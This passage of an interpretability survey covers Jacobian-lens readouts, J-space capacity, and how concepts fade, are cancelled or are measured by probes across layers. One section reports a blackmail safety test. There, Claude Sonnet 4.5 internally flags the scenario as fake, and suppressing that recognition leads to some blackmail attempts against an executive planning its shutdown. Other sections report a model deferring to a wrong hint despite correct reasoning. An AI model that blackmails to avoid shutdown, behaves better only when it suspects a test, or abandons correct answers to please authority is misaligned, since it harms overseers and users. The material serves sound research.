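In the early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold. Even for the most evenly balanced blends, the stream usually ended up near one country or the other, depending on the sentence. The test covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each.

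The lens gave a matching result. For unblended inputs, the country's name began to appear a few layers from the bottom. For the most ambiguous blends, a country's name did not appear until layer 38.

Near 38% of depth, then, the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word. Because this is a change in the model and not only in the lens, it makes the boundary more credible, but it doesn't show that the early layers lack concepts the model could put into words. The names of unblended countries are such concepts, and they were readable well below the boundary.

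Wang and Reid measured how much $\alpha$ has to change for $s$ to go from 10% to 90%. The change would be 0.8 if $s$ were proportional to $\alpha$, but it was only 0.10 in Qwen3.6-27B, so Claude is not the only model that switches abruptly.

### Intermediate results appear in order

If the lens shows what a model is currently working with, the steps of a calculation should appear in order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, which it answered correctly without writing out any steps. The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49.

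None of the three numbers was visible in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the rankings together until around 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. In patching experiments, which replace activations at chosen layers, the calculation depended on the same depths.

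This seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues, who found no sign in Llama 3.1 8B that numbers needed later in a calculation stay important in higher layers, but the two results come from different positions. Csordás and colleagues altered the residual stream at the positions of the numbers themselves. If a model first copies all the numbers to the last position and then works through the steps there, the original positions will all stop mattering at about the same layer. The lens result for Opus 4.5 comes from the last position, where such steps would take place. The models also differ greatly in ability, so Llama may not work through the steps this way.

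The task can also affect the depth at which a concept becomes visible in the lens, and whether it appears at all, even when the model is using it. The researchers showed Claude passages with lines of a fixed width. When it only had to continue the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one such passage, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same kind of swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model must therefore also represent line length when it continues the text, but in a form the lens can't read.

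### How much fits into the J-space?

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the stream, so J-lens vectors can probably add up to any activation if enough of them are combined. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many may be used. They define the *J-space* as the set of vectors of the form

$$\sum_t c_t\, v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0,$$

where $v_t$ is the J-lens vector for token $t$ and at most $k$ of the coefficients $c_t$ are above zero. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. The point in this set closest to an activation is its J-space component.

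To decide how many J-lens vectors to use in reconstructing an activation, they added vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the model and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle band. Those 25 vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of the residual stream's content is outside the J-space.

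Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because one idea can bring up several related words. After the model read only the word "shark", its lens readout also included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers then had it read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were visible at any one time across all layers in the band, and only one or two at a single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were visible after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens shows as the individual words that belong to it.

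Wang and Reid ran a similar list test on Qwen3.6-27B and found room for 0.7 words. The original study found room for about six unrelated words. Wang and Reid compare their result with about 25 words, but that figure from the original study was a count of vectors. When they replaced the ranking criterion with a sparse reconstruction, their result rose to 2.0, so the method accounts for part of the difference between 0.7 and six. They interpret their numbers as limits of the lens, not of the model's memory.

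### Does the small part matter more than the rest?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with everything outside it, using concept vectors found without the lens. To get each vector, they recorded the activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which held 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder.

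In the main test, Claude thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item, scaling all the changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 5% for swapping the remainders and 88% for swapping plain J-lens vectors.

This result is less surprising because J-lens vectors are, by construction, the directions that make a model say particular words, so they should be good at changing which word it says. The comparison also scales the component to the same length as the remainder. A component with 6.5% of the variance normally has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so this scaling makes it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is. The comparison therefore measures which direction has more effect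 per unit of length, not how much each contributes at its natural size.

Two follow-ups are more convincing. The researchers repeated the swap of the remainders while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, and the 5% fell to zero, so even that small effect had passed through the J-space. They also ran the comparison on 90 two-hop questions, where the swapped concept is never the word the model says. Swapping J-space components changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainders and 6% for the remainders with the J-space held fixed.

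Swaps still fail often. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly visible in the lens before the swap, and number words did worst.

### Signs that the model recognises a test

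In a well-known safety test, Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The test is meant to show whether Claude will resort to blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, before it had written anything, and found "fake" and "fictional" near the top of the lens's list. In 71% of runs, the model went on to say in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

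Ablating the J-lens vectors of 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark" throughout the middle band reduced the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs, or 7%. In most runs the model still refused, often on ethical grounds.

An interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work points out that the ablation makes the model less likely to *write* words like "test". Since a model continues from its own text, leaving out "this is clearly a test" could change its behaviour even if the concept had no other effect. This confound arises whenever an intervention alters a long sampled answer, and it is much smaller in tests of a single next token.

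The unablated runs suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In about 52 of them the model never mentioned a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of those 52. At a rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts. But those runs were not randomly selected, and the numbers are small. A cleaner experiment would prevent the model from writing the words while leaving its intermediate layers alone.

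### False positives and missing concepts

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a list could contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" with nothing to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways to build vectors for longer phrases but expect that these can be improved.

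At some positions the lens's top tokens make no sense, and nobody has established whether they are noise or unrecognised concepts. The invited reviewer expects the lens to produce some false positives, because the average of many Jacobians only roughly estimates any one concept's direction. On this view, the lens is better for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it.

A single striking word in a J-lens readout may be there by chance, and a control helps correct for this. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses the lens on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to look for premises that an agent still represents after giving in to a majority. It records how often a premise's tokens are among the top 100 and subtracts the rate for a control entity, so chance appearances cancel out on average.

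Barez and colleagues also list the noisy readouts from early layers as a limitation. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain such concepts in a form that the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### What kinds of direction does the lens favour?

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from a theorem that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best-fitting linear map from layer $l$ to the average final state. The lens would then be the best possible linear forecast of that state. It has two sources of error in practice, because real activations are not exactly Gaussian and later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Yan and colleagues conclude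 that this explains why the lens fails in early layers.

In late layers, a change at one position has much of its effect at that same position, which fits the finding that the last band shows the next token. Building the lens from only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects made it better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. Yan and colleagues include a term for this, so the objection applies mainly to treating the lens as a near-optimal forecast. The spider example also suggests that the gap is partly useful, because a lens that forecasts the output perfectly would be worse at showing intermediate steps. In that example, $x$ was always 0 or 1, which is far from Gaussian, and the difference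 between the two slopes kept "eight" out of the readout.

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split its strength in the lens into three factors:

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final stream. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it points the same way in different contexts. Suppose one direction has an average effect of 10 that points the same way at all later positions ($\rho_\tau = 1$) but mostly cancels across contexts ($\rho_c = 0.1$). Its strength is $10 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 1$. A direction with an average effect of 3 and both consistency factors at 0.9 has a strength of about 2.4, so the lens gives it more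 weight.

None of the factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. The theory therefore allows the J-space to explain very little variance, as it does in Claude, or a lot. The theory also affects how to interpret the middle band. The lens averages over later positions, which favours concepts that persist, such as a topic, over those that change with every word, such as a part of speech. This is part of the reason it shows lasting, abstract concepts. But it favours them at every layer, so the averaging can't by itself explain why they first appear at about 38%.

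J-lens directions from a layer halfway through each of four open language models were consistently more coherent than random directions. The researchers also trained two-layer transformers to track three hidden variables that persisted for different lengths of time, and the lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicts. The researchers propose variants of the lens tuned to information that changes quickly, which might show syntax better.

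### Does the band depend on where the lens is aimed?

The standard J-lens always measures effects on the final layer, which is furthest from the early ones. Wang and Reid had to change this to study *looped transformers*, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. They treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer and used lenses that measure effects at several points along the way.

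Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and it was trained with the output step applied at the end of every loop. The lens found a band of layers with readable concepts in each loop. Given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens showed only "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second. But a linear map from one loop to the next did not preserve "Italy". Each loop seems to turn its result into something close to output tokens, and the next loop computes the concepts again. Swapping a concept therefore worked more often when done in several loops, changing the answer in 38% of trials for loops 2 to 4 together, compared with 21–29% for any single loop.

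Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in this study, with no separate training target at the end of each repetition. Asked about the capital of the country famous for sushi, it gave different results depending on where the lens was aimed:

| Lens aimed at the end of repetition | "Tokyo" ranks first at repetition |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2–3 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 10–11 |
| 16 | 14–15 |

"Tokyo" was present by the second or third repetition, but the last lens alone would suggest that it appears near the end of the model, because each lens could detect it only one or two repetitions before its target. Huginn keeps the concept available by recomputing it from the input, which it receives again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid cut off that input halfway through, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000.

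The main swap experiments gave these success rates:

| Swap | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model is about to name | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| The intermediate step in a two-hop question | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One concept across many kinds of question | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Huginn's low scores partly reflect its limited ability, since it answered only 28% of the two-hop questions correctly without any intervention. One of the original results did not carry over to Qwen3.6-27B at all. Claude could usually name a concept that researchers injected while it read the prompt, but Qwen could not.

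The lens seems able to detect some concepts that the model is holding without using, although Wang and Reid argue that it can't because such concepts have no influence on the output. The matrix $J_l$ is an average over other texts, so it doesn't change with the current prompt. A concept that isn't affecting the current output will still show up if its direction usually affects output, as "orange" did while Claude copied a sentence about a painting. In Wang and Reid's version of that test, Qwen scored 0.38 when instructed to think of a concept and 0.07 in the control condition.

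The Huginn result is a more serious problem for claims about depth, because it shows that a lens can make a concept appear to arrive much later than it does. Ordinary transformers are less affected. In Qwen3.6-27B, the lens could recover "Italy" from 39 layers below its target. But the band starts about that far below the top of the model, so the lens may not be able to read lower layers. Aiming a lens at the start of the band, instead of the final layer, would show whether the layers below the band contain concepts that the current lens misses.

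## How do concepts fade, get overwritten or get removed?

In the last layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens mostly shows the next token, and the concepts that filled its lists in the middle layers have dropped out. When a concept is readable at one layer but not at a higher one, there are four possible explanations:

- Dilution: the stream grows, so the concept makes up a smaller part of it.
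- Rotation: a layer moves the concept to another direction.
- Cancellation: a layer writes the opposite vector, which removes the concept.
- Left behind: the concept stays at the token position where it formed and never reaches the position the researcher examines.

### How to tell the four apart

Suppose an early layer marks a passage as Spanish by writing the vector $v = (3, 0, 0)$. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measure how much of such a vector is left in a later stream $h$ with the *projection ratio*:

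$$\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all of $v$ is still there and 0 if none of it is. In the table, later layers have also added an unrelated component of size 40.

| What happened | Later stream | Projection ratio | New probe at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | $(3, 40, 0)$ | 1 | Works |
| Rotation | $(0, 40, 3)$ | 0 | Works |
| Cancellation | $(0, 40, 0)$ | 0 | Fails |
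| Left behind | $(0, 40, 0)$ here, $(3, 40, 0)$ at an earlier position | 0 | Fails here, works at the earlier position |

The projection ratio can't distinguish rotation from cancellation, but a newly trained probe can. If the researcher examines only one position, a cancelled concept looks the same as one left behind at an earlier position, so earlier positions need probes too. The most direct evidence of cancellation is a later component whose own output has a negative projection ratio with $v$.

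### Dilution in a growing stream

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and found that the residual stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. That makes the stream 4.9 times as long over that range, whereas equal additions at right angles to each other would make it 2.9 times as long. Later layers must therefore add longer vectors, or vectors that point partly in the same direction as the stream.

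Take a component of length 10 in a stream of length 100. After 30 layers, the stream has length $100 \times 1.045^{30} \approx 375$, so the component's share falls from 10% to

$$\frac{10}{375} \approx 2.7\%.$$

Every block reads a normalised copy of the stream, in which the component is about a quarter as strong as before. No layer has erased anything, and the projection ratio is still 1.

The effect on a probe depends on the direction of the new content. If all of it is at right angles to the component, a probe works as well as before. Suppose instead that the rest of the stream is random and spread evenly over GPT2-XL's 1,600 dimensions. Its standard deviation along the concept's direction is then $100/\sqrt{1600} = 2.5$ at the start and about 9.4 after 30 layers. If the concept adds 10 when present and nothing when absent, a probe with its threshold at 5 is right 98% of the time at the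 start and 70% at the end. Real activations have more structure than this, which a probe may be able to exploit.

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that the stream grows because normalisation makes old content hard to delete but easy to overshadow. To delete $v$, a layer has to write exactly $-v$, but it reads only $v$ divided by the length of the stream. Suppose a layer's weights are set to delete a vector of length 10 from a stream of length 100. The layer reads a strength of 0.1 and writes $-10$. If the stream instead has length 125, the layer reads 0.08 and writes $-8$, which leaves 2 behind. A layer can overshadow $v$ without this calibration by writing new content at a larger size.

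Heimersheim and Turner acknowledge that this explanation is a guess, and their measurements show that it can't hold everywhere. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream gets shorter at some layers, which is possible only if those layers cancel part of it. The growth rate also varies between models, so the 2.7% applies to GPT2-XL and not to transformers in general.

### Components that cancel earlier output

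Janiak and colleagues found a clear case of cancellation in a four-layer model. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the stream, with a projection ratio near 1, until the third layer. Six of the eight attention heads in that layer then write in the opposite direction, and together they typically remove about 91% of the vector. When the researchers hid the first head's output from these six heads, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. This shows that the six heads cancel the vector in response to it, not by coincidence.

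Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components free up space in a crowded residual stream, and Janiak and colleagues seem to have found an example. They define erasure as three steps, in which one component writes a vector, others use it, and another removes it. However, they demonstrate only the writing and the removal, and don't identify what uses the vector in between.

Cancellation can make the results of *direct logit attribution* misleading. This common method applies the model's output step to a single component's output to see which tokens it promotes. One test prompt says that something is in the cupboard and ends with "either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Under this method, the first-layer head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But the result stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so the head was not using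 the prompt to choose between them. The method also doesn't account for the later heads that subtract most of what this head wrote.

A head can also cancel a prediction without removing the concept behind it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that does this. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's score, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers ablated everything the head does except this kind of suppression, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. "Love" ranks lower in a lens's output at the last position, but the head has changed nothing at the position of the first "love".

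This head and a similar one also account for 39% of the self-repair in one task, because they have less to suppress once a researcher deletes the heads that copy a name to the output.

### Neighbouring layers that undo each other's work

These early examples come from single heads in small models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found widespread cancellation in five of seven families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Over about 100,000 tokens, the additions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, with the strongest opposition in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If two additions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

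To test whether the second layer responds to the first, researchers changed the strength of the first layer's addition before the second layer read it. When they strengthened the addition, the second layer opposed it more, roughly in proportion. When they removed the addition entirely, the second layer often wrote in the addition's direction instead, as if replacing it.

When two layers oppose each other, the second cancels some directions and strengthens others. Patrawala and colleagues took the directions in which the first layer had written most and estimated how the second layer responds to a small increase along each one. A response of −1 cancels the increase completely, and 0 leaves it unchanged. The responses clustered around −1 and 0.5 in opposing pairs, and around 0 in other pairs.

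The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Opposition is indeed more common at tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurs in about 12 pairs of neighbouring layers at a line break but in fewer than 8 at the word "sustainability". But the researchers did not test the hypothesis directly or identify which concepts the layers remove.

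Some of the apparent removal could also be rotation, because the response score measures only changes along the original direction. Training a new probe after the second layer would distinguish removal from rotation.

Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Heimersheim and Turner also studied mainly GPT2-XL, so their idea that transformers overshadow old content instead of cancelling it may fit GPT-2 better than newer models.

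### The early loss of token identity

Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means "north" or "east". At some point the model has to replace these pieces with the meaning of the whole word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for this step by training linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours.

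At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" became hard for the probes to read. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens, including earlier tokens of the same names. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name or word.

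They also tried to use the drop to find the words and phrases that a model treats as units. Of the sequences they extracted from Wikipedia text, 45% were multi-token words or names in Llama-2-7b, but only 5% in Llama-3-8b. The method also missed most such words and names in the text. One reason for the difference between the models may be that Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words need splitting.

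The probes found that earlier tokens stop being linearly readable, but "erasure" is too strong a word for this. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the vector at the last position almost surely still determines which tokens came before. The probes can't show whether the model has discarded the old direction for good or encoded the tokens in a nonlinear form.

Some model designers now treat the fading of token identity as a defect. *TIDE* (2026) proposes an architecture that gives every layer direct access to information about the current token, separately from the residual stream.

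### Correct counts that don't reach the output

Language models often fail to count the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked whether the count is missing from the model or is lost before the output. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

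Linear probes did much better, reading the count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words that were not in their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer. Some of the information seems not to have reached that token.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the right answer, and treated a widening gap as a sign of suppression.

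| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP block in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost every question, and its last layers strengthen that habit. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

But the gap between the wrong and right answers can widen while both become more likely, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that a component works against the right answer. If the wrong answer rises from 5% to 50% and the right one from 4% to 30%, the gap grows from 1 to 20 points. Because the researchers selected wrong answers, the gap also had to end up positive. Patching gives some independent evidence of suppression. The researchers ran an altered prompt and restored one component at a time to its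 value from the original prompt. Restoring one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced the model's preference for the original answer by 10–15% of the difference in that preference between the two prompts.

The probes trained by Datta and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that models often compute the right count internally. Each probe was trained for one letter, so a probe for "p" could count the p's in "apple" from information about the word's spelling, even if the model had never singled out "p". If that probe counted the p's equally well when the prompt asked about "a", its success would be evidence that the model represents spelling, not that it has computed the answer.

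### Output that stays after its last use

The opposite can happen too, when a vector stays in the stream although the model no longer needs it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers. The final stream in these models is the sum of five vectors,

$$e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2,$$

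where $e$ is the token vector, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attention outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the MLP outputs.

Of the 40 models in this test, 17 relied on both attention layers. In those models, the researchers deleted $a_1$ as soon as the first MLP block had read it, and the top prediction stayed the same at least 98.5% of the time in all 17. They also deleted $m_1$ just before the output step, after the second layer had read it. The prediction then stayed the same at least 91% of the time in 12 models, but only 2–47% of the time in the other five.

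In normal operation, no layer removes $a_1$. A probe could still read its content from the stream, but the model's answer no longer depends on that copy because $m_1$ contains what the later layers use. This suggests why a model might not need to remove leftover vectors, since they do little harm if later blocks don't use them. However, these are tiny models trained on a single task, so they are weak evidence of how common such leftovers are in language models.

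### When the concept is still there but the probe or lens misses it

A concept can drop down a lens's list without getting weaker, because its rank also depends on the scores of other tokens. While Claude copied the word "crookedly" and concentrated on citrus fruits, "edly" replaced "orange" in the final layers. Suppose "orange" keeps a score of 5 while "edly" rises from 3 to 9. If these are the only two tokens, the probability of "orange" falls from 88% to 2%.

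Probes can fail for a different reason, which may explain a recent claim that deferring to experts erases knowledge. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models multiple-choice medical questions with a wrong hint, such as a note that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. They trained probes to read the correct letter from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with one. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, probe accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Both linear and nonlinear probes failed, so the researchers concluded that the hint erases the correct answer.

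With four options, a probe that detected nothing would be right about 25% of the time. An accuracy of 5% means the probes consistently predicted a different letter. Without the hint, the correct letter on these questions was also the model's upcoming output, so the probes may have learned to predict that output. Such a probe would switch to the hinted letter as soon as the model did, even if the correct answer were still encoded along another direction. The nonlinear probes don't rule this out, because they were trained on the same data. New probes trained on prompts with hints would be a better test.

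Gemma's written reasoning also suggests that the knowledge can survive the hint. In one example from Joswin and colleagues, the model reaches the correct medical findings, then chooses the option that contradicts them.

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) probes models that have undergone unlearning by training a decoder at each layer to generate the supposedly forgotten answers, then testing it on answers held out from its training. It finds that current methods mostly stop the knowledge from affecting the output, but much of it can still be recovered from the intermediate layers.

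Deliberately erasing a concept's direction at one layer may not remove the concept from later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses LEACE, a method that edits activations so that a linear probe can no longer predict a chosen quantity from them. The quantity here was an object's spatial extent. After the next attention block, a probe could again explain 90.9% of the variation in spatial extent, compared with 91.2% without the edit. The block must have rebuilt the linear representation from information that the edit left in place.

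The edit still made redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance, harder to read at the end of the encoder. A probe there explained 86.5% of the variation in redshift, compared with 91.8% without the edit and 90.8% with a control edit. A concept can therefore become readable again within one block even if the rest of the computation doesn't fully recover.

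## How is the layer at which a concept first appears measured?

Researchers usually train a linear probe at every layer to detect the concept, and report the first layer whose probe passes a threshold, called the concept's *onset depth*. The onset depth depends on the model, but also on the threshold, the wording of the examples, the kind of probe and the token it is applied to.

### From examples to a layer number

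A careful measurement has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as a true and a false version of the same statement.
2. Choose a token position, often the last token of the prompt, and record the residual stream there after every layer.
3. Train one probe per layer on some of the pairs.
4. Score each probe on the remaining pairs, and then on texts from a different source or with different wording.
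5. Report the first layer whose score reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

The score is often the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Suppose the probes in a five-layer model score as follows:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

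The onset is layer 2, or 40% of depth, with a threshold of 0.80, and layer 4, or 80% of depth, with a threshold of 0.95. Two papers with identical data on a model could therefore seem to disagree because they used different thresholds.

Some researchers look for a sudden rise in accuracy instead. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) defined a "jumping point" as the first layer where the probe's accuracy is at least 1.1 times its accuracy at the layer below. In the example this is layer 2, since 0.81/0.62 is 1.31. But if accuracy climbs from 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, the concept has no jumping point. Jin and colleagues concluded that models acquire simple concepts in lower layers than complex ones, though they partly defined "simple" by how early the probes succeeded.

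Some curves have no clear onset. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to predict how strongly the model prefers one task over others. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2 of 62 and rose smoothly to 0.83 near the middle. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts in 35 models and found that the separation between examples with and without a concept often has several peaks. In such cases, the whole curve is more informative than any single layer.

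### How many layers and examples?

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used probes to predict from the prompt alone whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. They first tested Qwen2.5 models at five depths (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), so a signal that arose at 5% would count as arising at 25%. The average onset was 14 percentage points later for maths problems than for factual questions. When they tested 21 depths, the average onset was 28% for maths and 7% for facts, a gap of 21 points.

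In the second run, the AUROC had to reach 0.65 at two consecutive depths. With 50 test examples of each kind, a probe that has learned nothing reaches 0.65 about once in 200 tries, so requiring only one success would produce a false onset about 10% of the time over 21 independent tries. Requiring two in a row makes false onsets less likely, but probably by less than it seems, because neighbouring layers are so similar that a chance success at one will often recur at the next.

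Very small samples are even less reliable. In one case from Ghosh and colleagues, the probe scored 0.71 at its onset on 16 examples but 0.33 on another 12. They advise treating that result as noise.

The size of the probe's training set can also change the measured onset. *From Encoding to Generation*, a 2026 paper on empathy, probed layer 11 of a model for ten emotions and reported an accuracy of 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320. If the threshold were 60%, layer 11 would meet it only with the larger set.

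The layer with the highest score is often even less stable. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 random splits of the data, and layer 30, the layer selected most often, had the highest score in only 16. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), several late layers scored a perfect 1.000 on a synthetic test, so the choice of a best layer was arbitrary. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high, so *Why2Speak* (2026) selects the layer within the training data and calculates the final score on separate data.

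### What the words alone give away

A probe may succeed because of particular words. Maruyama and Pace found that a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts scored about 0.9 in Olmo 3 7B near the very start of training, but only 0.6 to 0.8 after they reworded the test prompts.

The usual check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. Most studies use TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is in other texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only if it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common label.

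Many probes do only a little better than simple text baselines. For the ten emotions, TF-IDF was right 54.6% of the time, a probe on the token embeddings 54.5%, and the probe at layer 11 63.6%, so the layers up to that point added only about nine percentage points. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that classifiers using only the text came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes' AUROC. Probes add more for sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports 0.97 for activations and 0.83 for TF-IDF, which doesn't capture that "not bad" is praise.

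The text baseline also changes how to interpret Ghosh and colleagues' early onsets. At the onset layer, the probe failed to beat TF-IDF in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. An onset at 7% of depth is therefore poor evidence that the model has already assessed how consistently it will answer. At its best layer, the probe beat TF-IDF in all 24 combinations, which suggests that the model does add information beyond the text baseline, but in later layers. On GSM8K, where the wording was a weak predictor, the onsets were at 30–60% of depth. A stricter definition of onset would require the probe to beat the text baseline by a stated margin.

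But failing to beat the baseline doesn't show that the concept is absent. A model can represent harmfulness properly even in a dataset where a single word gives it away. Testing on reworded prompts helps to show whether a score reflects the concept or the wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite prompts with the same meaning but different sentence patterns. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts have to be reworded. When only the harmless prompts had new phrasing, Maruyama and Pace again saw high scores early in training, probably because the phrasing itself had become a cue.

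### How much does the probe learn by itself?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a task a flexible probe solves on its own. A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

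They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers:

| Probe | Layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

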